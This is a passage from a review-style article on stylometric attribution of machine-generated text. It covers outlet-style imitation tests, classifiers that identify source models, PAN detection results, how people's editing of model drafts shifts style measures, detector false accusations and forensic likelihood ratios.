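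DACTYL did not measure whether the articles resembled their target outlets. Each prompt named an outlet and told the model to copy the style of a sample article. The samples came from ISOT, a fake-news dataset whose true articles are all from Reuters, so a model could be told to write for *The Guardian* in the style of a Reuters article.

The same dataset caused trouble for a fake-news classifier that Xiao and Mayer (2023), in *SoK*, re-examined. The classifier was 99.5% accurate on ISOT, but it could have achieved this by learning to recognize Reuters. To find out, Xiao and Mayer took 100 excerpts each from Reuters and the *New York Times* in May 2023. They made half of each set false by changing names, statistics and verbs while keeping the style. This is how often the classifier labeled the excerpts "true":

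| Source | Accurate excerpts | Falsified excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 0% | 2% |
| *New York Times* | 71% | 74% |

The classifier's verdict depended almost entirely on the outlet and hardly at all on whether the excerpt was accurate. The direction of this effect is odd, because all of the classifier's examples of true news came from Reuters. It also conflicts with the 73% accuracy that the study reports on unedited Reuters excerpts. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the outlet can confuse such a classifier, but the exact rates are doubtful.

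*A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) tests fake-news detectors on false stories that a language model rewrote in the style of CNN or the *New York Times*, and on true stories rewritten in the style of the tabloids *National Enquirer* and *The Sun*. The rewriting worsened the detectors' calibration, which is how closely their confidence matches how often they are right. But a false story can fool a detector just by sounding respectable, so this result doesn't show that the rewritten stories matched the house style of a particular outlet.

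### Models tuned to an outlet

Some publishers now train models on their own articles. The BBC receives over 250 stories a day from about 150 local reporters at regional newspapers, and Cooper says adapting one to BBC style can take half an hour. Style Assist uses a BBC-trained model to redraft these stories, which journalists then revise. NewscastStudio's *BBC begins public trials of two generative AI news-workflow tools* (2025) reported the start of Style Assist's public trial in June 2025.

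The BBC's evaluation covers accuracy in more detail than style. Assessors checked whether the source material supported each claim in 2,400 generated sentences. For style, the team developed measures of flow, structure, tone and clarity, but Cooper gives no scores. An article can also be clear and well structured without sounding like the BBC.

Style Assist would suit an attribution test well if BBC journalists also rewrote some of the stories by hand. Each of those stories would then exist in three versions with nearly the same content. The test could compare the model's draft with the local reporter's original as the floor and the BBC journalist's rewrite as the ceiling.

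In *Reading the News*, Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026) further trained models on 14.6 million articles from the Swedish publisher Bonnier News, after removing near-duplicates shared among its publications. The models then wrote opening paragraphs for articles outside the training data. The further training raised one model's score from 25.8 to 31.1 on a variant of chrF, which measures overlap with the published paragraph.

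Part of this gain may come from knowledge, since the same model's score on a general-knowledge quiz rose from 60 to 71. Measuring overlap with the published text has the same weakness here as in SHAPED, because matching names and facts raise the score as well as matching style. The training data mixed daily newspapers, local papers and magazines, so the model may have learned an average of the company's publications rather than the style of any one.

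### A worked design for an outlet test

None of these studies combines unlabeled text, matched events, a ceiling and a floor. Suppose that a researcher wants to know whether a model can write like three English-language outlets, A, B and C. A sound test could follow these steps:

1. Match events. For each event, find an article from every outlet published within the same few days. Discard agency copy and near-duplicates.
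2. Split by date and by journalist. Train the classifier on earlier events and test it on later ones, with no journalist in both sets. Classifiers can distinguish individual journalists within Reuters, so after a random split they might recognize the reporter instead of the outlet.
3. Strip the labels. Remove bylines, datelines, copyright lines, outlet names and phrases such as "told Reuters". The bylines have to stay until the split is complete.
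4. Write one neutral list of facts for each test event, using only facts that all three articles contain. The events should be more recent than the model's training data, so that it cannot have memorized the articles.
5. Ask the model for four articles from each list: one in the style of each outlet, with the same number of sample articles from the training period, and one with no outlet named and no samples.
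6. Run the classifier, trained only on human articles, on the real test articles (the ceiling), the imitations, and the articles with no outlet named (the floor). All of them should be about the same length.

Two extra runs would help to explain the scores. In one, the researcher standardizes spelling, quotation marks and dashes in all the training and test texts. If accuracy on the imitations falls sharply, the model had mainly copied surface conventions. In the other, the researcher runs the classifier on articles from a fourth outlet. If it confidently assigns most of them to A, a high score for A is weak evidence of imitation, and the classifier needs a reject option.

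Here are invented results for 200 test events. The figures are the share of articles that the classifier assigns to each outlet:

| Outlet | Real articles (ceiling) | Imitations of the outlet | No outlet named (floor) | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 68% | 60% | 0.40 |
| B | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0.50 |
| C | 90% | 60% | 15% | 0.60 |

Each outlet needs its own floor. The classifier assigns every article to one of the three outlets, so the floors always add up to 100% and average 33%, the same as chance. Using that average would hide that the model's ordinary news writing already looks like outlet A's.

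A has the highest raw score for imitations but the lowest rescaled score, because the instruction to imitate A added only eight points. With 200 events, a gain of that size could be due to chance. The gains of 25 points for B and 45 for C are far too large to be explained that way.

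## Tracing generated text to its source

A classifier trained on texts by several language models can identify which of them wrote a new text. The methods are the same as those for identifying authors and news outlets, but different features are useful. For example, a phrase that a model uses in every imitation makes the imitations less like their target authors, but is strong evidence of which model wrote them.

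### Three possible sources

The source of an imitation can mean the model that generated it, the person who prompted the model, or the author it imitates. Suppose a fraudster uses Gemini to write an email in the style of a company director. A model classifier may identify Gemini, and an author classifier may wrongly attribute the email to the director, but neither identifies the fraudster.

The prompter's style seems to leave little trace in generated text. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people wrote notes for personal texts such as wedding vows, and OpenAI's o4-mini turned the notes into drafts. Drafts based on one person's notes were no more alike in style than drafts based on different people's notes. Unless the prompter also edited the text, an investigator trying to identify them will usually need other evidence, such as account records.

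Whether a test finds the model or the imitated author can depend on how many words it counts. Pawłowski and Walkowiak (2026), in *Stylometric Approach to AI-generated Texts*, took 744 excerpts from twentieth-century French fiction by 22 authors. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, summarized the excerpts and wrote new stories from the summaries in the authors' styles. A nearest-neighbor classifier then compared the texts by their most frequent words:

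| Words counted | Right source (human or one of five models) | Right author, human texts | Right imitated author, generated texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% | 73% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 87% | 68% |
| 5,000 | 42% | 89% | 86% |

Attribution based on the 100 most frequent words, which are mostly function words, worked fairly well for text by human authors but poorly for generated imitations of them, so the models had mostly kept their own habits in using these words.

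The 86% in the last row is weak evidence of good imitation. The summaries came from the authors' books, so names and plots could reveal the author. Each story also had up to five generated versions. With 5,000 words, a text's nearest neighbors may often have been other models' versions of the same story, which would point to the right author but the wrong model.

Prompting can also affect the result. When a story was too short, Pawłowski and Walkowiak asked the model for a longer one, and the stories from these second requests clustered separately from the others. A classifier trained on texts from one prompting procedure may therefore do worse on texts from another.

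### Six models and the people they imitated

Gupta and Ishihara tried to trace the Amazon reviews from their imitation experiment. They trained random forests to sort reviews into seven classes, one for each of the six models and one for humans. The accuracy was almost the same with three different inputs:

- counts of single words and word pairs: 86.7%
- the same counts with less weight on words that occur in many texts (TF-IDF): 86.8%
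- LUAR embeddings: 86.5%

Random guessing among seven classes would be right 14% of the time. Simple word counts were enough to tell the models apart, and a neural network trained on writing by a million Reddit users did no better than the word counts.

The researchers used cross-validation and kept all texts connected with each reviewer in the same part, or fold, of the data. Otherwise, the classifier could have been trained and tested on the same reviewer's favorite phrases. This was especially important for Gemini 3 Pro, which copied many sentences from the reviewers. With a random split, a copied sentence in a test review could also have appeared in the training data, labeled "human".

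The classifiers correctly identified over 95% of human reviews but under 74% of Gemini 3 Pro's. They most often mistook Gemini's reviews for human ones, and sometimes for Claude Opus 4.5's or DeepSeek 3.2's, but they rarely attributed human reviews to Gemini. This may be because Gemini's reviews copied sentences that people had written, while the human reviews contained none of Gemini's. A "human" verdict was less reliable than the 95% suggests, because some of the reviews labeled human were Gemini's. The classifiers also often confused GPT 5.2 with GPT 5.2 Pro.

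To find out which words gave the models away, Gupta and Ishihara used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a classifier's decisions. The most useful words were ordinary ones, such as "I've", "it's", "don't" and "The". The same words mattered for most of the classes, but to different degrees. A few were more specific:

- "Compared" was the most important word for identifying Grok 4.1 Fast.
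- "great" ranked second for humans, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with it in the top 20.
- "My" was in the top 20 only for DeepSeek 3.2.

Six contractions appear twice among the 20 most useful plain word-count features, probably because the software treated "don't" with a straight apostrophe and "don't" with a curly one as different words. If so, some of the accuracy came from typography, and a forger could remove that clue with a single find-and-replace. Rerunning the experiment with only one kind of apostrophe would show how much the clue contributed to accuracy.

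### Recognizing a model from a few examples

Model signatures also include grammar. *Do LLMs write like humans?*, a 2024 study summarized in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025), used 66 linguistic features to sort texts written by humans and six models, with 66% accuracy. Models trained to follow instructions used present participial clauses, such as "leaving the door open", two to five times as often as people did. GPT-4o and its smaller version used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did.

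A classifier of this kind needs many texts from each language model and retraining when a new one comes out. In 2024, Rivera Soto and colleagues proposed using style embeddings to avoid this. They train the embedding network only on text by human authors. Adding a language model then takes a handful of its texts, as adding an author does in a nearest-neighbor lookup.

Another option is to give the examples to a language model. Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large analyze political statements. Claude then classified each analysis by which of the four had written it. It was right 70% of the time without examples and 99.6% with ten examples per model, compared with 25% for guessing. The examples and the test texts were about different statements. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B reached only 39% with examples,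 so the method depends heavily on the classifying model.

Dietrich also fine-tuned T5, a small Google language model, on the analyses. It scored an F1 of 0.99 when the training and test statements were different, and 0.98 on a further 24 new statements. About 440 training texts were enough to achieve most of this performance.

These conditions made the source easy to identify. All the models had the same instructions and produced the same kind of text, none was imitating another writer, and GPT-5.2 used the phrase "not verifiable as stated" almost every time.

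Imitating a person can weaken a model's signature, as further results from Wang and colleagues suggest. The table shows how often the detector GPTZero took generated emails for human writing:

| Model | No samples of the person's emails | Five samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.1% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.9% | 54.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.7% | 43.6% |

The effect also depends on the genre. For news articles, samples made little difference to GPT-4o's near-zero score. Since GPTZero only distinguishes human from machine text, its errors do not show whether a seven-way classifier would also have failed to identify which model wrote the text.

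### Style embeddings and a language-model judge

Abbas compared style embeddings with a language-model judge on the easier task of finding the human text in a pair. Each of 600 human texts was split into a 500-word opening and a 500-word continuation, and GPT-4o and Llama 70B Instruct had also continued every opening. The embedding method used Wegmann's network and chose the continuation with the higher cosine similarity to the opening. The judge, GPT-4o, read the opening and both continuations and chose one as genuine.

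The table shows how often each method was right. Guessing would be right half of the time:

| Genre | GPT-4o text: embeddings | GPT-4o text: judge | Llama text: embeddings | Llama text: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 70% | 96% | 67% | 100% |
| Academic articles | 55% | 73% | 55% | 87% |
| TV and film scripts | 95% | 68% | 88% | 91% |
| News | 84% | 67% | 88% | 85% |
| Blogs | 85% | 69% | 85% | 95% |
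| Podcast transcripts | 100% | 33% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 81.5% | 67.7% | 80.5% | 84.7% |

The embeddings' lead on GPT-4o's text is statistically significant, but the judge's lead on Llama's text is not. Results also vary widely by genre, which the averages don't show. The embeddings were right on every podcast transcript, perhaps because people's speech contains hesitations and loose sentences that the models' polished versions lacked. GPT-4o did worse than chance on podcasts when the alternative was its own text, so it must have tended to choose the polished version.

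GPT-4o may have succeeded as a judge of fiction by recognizing some of the real continuations from its training data rather than by comparing style. The stories came from Project Gutenberg, whose books are widely available online. Testing GPT-4o on unpublished fiction would rule out this explanation.

GPT-4o was much better at spotting Llama's text than its own, while the embeddings did about equally well on both. Abbas suggests that a model may mistake text from its own family for human writing. However, not every model does worse on its own text in every task. Without examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized 79% of its own texts in Dietrich's experiment, compared with 62% of GPT-5.2's, 44% of Mistral's and 97% of Gemini's.

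### Results from the PAN competitions

The PAN competitions test detectors on texts that the participants have not seen. In PAN's main detection task, *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026), programs had to decide whether a person or a machine wrote a text. The organizers had told the language models to change their style.

One of the measures was C@1, a form of accuracy that rewards a program for leaving hard cases unanswered instead of getting them wrong. It assumes the program would have got the same share of the unanswered cases right as it did of the whole test. A program with 80 right answers, 10 wrong and 10 unanswered out of 100 scores (80 + 10 × 0.8)/100, or 0.88. If it had answered the last ten and got half of them right, it would have scored 0.85.

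In *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026*, Thorat (2026) reports a mean score of 0.974 out of 1 and second place on the leaderboard, and credits careful selection of the training data. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) reports that, in a related task on the reasoning texts of language models, features specific to one generator separated the classes strongly in training but never occurred in texts from a different domain. Measures of vocabulary and compressibility still worked, so the team used only such general features for the Voight-Kampff task.

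Mixed texts are much harder to classify. In a second task in 2025, programs had to identify how people and machines had shared the writing. The categories included texts with some parts by each and machine-written texts that a person had edited. *Overview of the ‘Voight-Kampff’ Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff et al., 2025) reports that the best of 21 systems had an F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.48 for the best of the organizers' baselines. These scores are not directly comparable with the 0.974, because this task had more categories and used a different measure. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) lists mixed and hidden authorship as a focus of that year's detection task too.

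### Drafts that people edit

Most tracing methods assume that a text has one source. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) points out that this assumption is becoming harder to make now that writers can leave parts of a text to a machine. Baumler and colleagues measured what happens when people edit a model's draft to sound like themselves.

The 81 participants each chose six writing tasks in which personal style mattered to them, such as a eulogy or an apology letter. They wrote two of the texts alone. For the others, o4-mini produced a draft from their notes, and they spent at least two minutes editing it. The researchers then measured LUAR cosine similarity. These are the estimates for the tasks in which participants rated personal style as most important:

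| Compared with | Draft | Edited text |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own unassisted writing | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Other texts by o4-mini | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Editing narrowed the gap between the texts' similarity to the model's style and their similarity to the participant's style from 0.22 to 0.13, but the texts remained closer to the model's. The changes were partly personal, because the edited texts resembled the participant's own writing more than other people's, but they resembled other participants' edited drafts even more. An author classifier and a model classifier could therefore attribute the same text to different sources, each based on real evidence.

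The participants caught only some of the model's stylistic habits. They removed 23% of its 254 em dashes and every "endeavor", and the edited texts had five times as many contractions as the drafts. But they removed words such as "exploring", "guiding" and "understanding" only twice each, although each appeared about 15 to 30 times in the drafts and the participants almost never used them in their own writing.

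The effect of editing varied greatly from text to text. One person changed about a third of an apology letter, partly by adding British spellings and asides. The letter's similarity to that person's writing rose by 0.20, and the detector Pangram's rating changed from almost certainly machine-written to almost certainly human-written. Another person changed about 9% of a set of wedding vows, and neither the similarity nor the Pangram rating moved in the intended direction.

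Mistakes can increase similarity. One participant added two sentences with a typo and no spaces after the commas, a habit that also appeared in that person's unassisted writing. The similarity rose from 0.57 to 0.80, then fell to 0.70 when the researchers corrected the errors.

The participants thought their edited texts represented their style just as well as the ones they had written alone. They may have overlooked the remaining traces, or LUAR may respond to features that people do not regard as part of their style. The measurements are also imprecise, because the researchers had only two short unassisted texts per person, on different subjects from the drafts. With texts this short, LUAR picked the right author out of 81 only 45% of the time.

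### New models, short texts and false accusations

Like an author classifier, a model classifier with a closed list assigns every text to a candidate on that list, even if a new model wrote it. To address this, Dietrich included an "unknown" class of texts by Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3. But the training data also included texts by both models, so T5 could learn to recognize them like any others. Testing whether it can identify text from an unknown model would require a model that was absent from training.

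New versions of a model cause a similar problem because they make a classifier's training texts out of date. Gupta and Ishihara describe their results as a snapshot. Their classifiers confused GPT 5.2 with GPT 5.2 Pro, which suggests that a model's family may be easier to identify than its exact version.

Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, need no list because they test one model at a time. Their method measures a text's average surprise per token under model A, the same measure used with per-author language models. If A wrote the text, this average should be close to A's entropy, the average surprise of A's own output. If another source B wrote it, the average should be close to the cross-entropy of B and A, which usually differs from A's entropy.

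In a simplified example, each model chooses between two tokens at random. Model A picks the first token 80% of the time, and model B picks it 50% of the time. A's surprise per token averages 0.50 on its own texts and 0.92 on B's. A test that attributes a text to A when the text's average surprise is at most 0.71, the midpoint, will wrongly attribute to A about 5% of B's 25-token texts but only about 0.2% of B's 100-token texts.

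Real models choose each token based on the previous ones, which makes the mathematics harder. Radvand and colleagues prove that the error rates still fall exponentially with text length. A user can set a limit on false attributions in advance. The proof applies only to sources that differ enough from A, and the method needs A's token probabilities or many samples from it. Imitations are also difficult to trace because the prompt changes those probabilities and an investigator seldom knows the prompt.

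The limit on false attributions matters because a mistake can do serious harm. Radvand and colleagues cite a study in which detectors labeled between 48% and 76% of English essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. They also describe a student whose work Turnitin's AI detector scored at 100%. A New York court annulled the misconduct finding against the student because the university had not considered contrary evidence or given the student a meaningful chance to respond. Vanderbilt, Johns Hopkins and the University of Pittsburgh have switched off Turnitin's detector.

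### Likelihood ratios instead of verdicts

Forensic scientists have an alternative to a yes-or-no verdict, which is to report the strength of the evidence as a likelihood ratio:

LR = p(evidence | same author) / p(evidence | different author)

A ratio of 1 favors neither side, and a ratio of 0.01 favors a different author as strongly as 100 favors the suspect. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* explains that the expert's job is to estimate this ratio, while the court assesses the prior odds.

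The LUAR distances from the Amazon reviews show what the ratio adds. Suppose that the distances for same-author and different-author pairs form bell curves of equal width, with the means and Cohen's d that Gupta and Ishihara report. The ratio then follows from the distance d:

ln(LR) = 34.7 × (0.284 − d)

Distances of 0.15 and 0.26 both fall below the same-author threshold, but the first gives a ratio of about 100 and the second only about 2.3. At 0.45, the average for GPT 5.2's imitations, the ratio is about 1/300. Real distances do not follow bell curves exactly, so very large or small ratios from such a formula are unreliable.

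A ratio can also be wrong, and the usual measure of how well a method's ratios perform is Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) for same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) for different-author pairs]

Lower Cllr is better, and a method that always gives a ratio of 1 has a Cllr of 1. The formula heavily penalizes strong evidence for the wrong side. A different-author pair with a ratio of 1/100 adds 0.014 to the sum that is averaged over such pairs, while one with a ratio of 100 adds 6.7.

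*Strength of forensic text comparison evidence from stylometric features* (Ishihara, 2017) applied this framework to chat messages by 115 people. The system separated same-author from different-author pairs with about 76% accuracy and a Cllr of 0.68 on 500-word samples, and with 94% accuracy and a Cllr of 0.22 on 2,500-word samples. Short texts therefore still provide evidence, but it is much weaker, and the ratio reflects this. More recently, *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) combined older stylometric measures with embeddings.

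Ishihara has since studied machine imitations of human writing. *Unveiling Identity Deception in Cybercrime* (Thompson and Ishihara, 2025) compares reviews by 50 Amazon customers with imitations by ChatGPT 3.5 and 4. *ChatGPT's ability to imitate writing styles* (Ishihara, 2026) analyzes such imitations using the forensic text comparison framework. Both studies stress that researchers should repeat these tests regularly as the models improve, a point that Gupta and Ishihara take up.

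Imitations make the denominator of the likelihood ratio harder to define. "Different author" usually means a random other person, but in a case of suspected forgery it means a model imitating the suspect. Gemini 3 Pro's imitations had an average distance of about 0.30 from the target author's reviews. If their distances were spread as widely as those of human pairs, a distance of 0.26 would have a likelihood ratio of 2.3 against a random person but about 0.8 against a Gemini imitation, which would slightly favor forgery.
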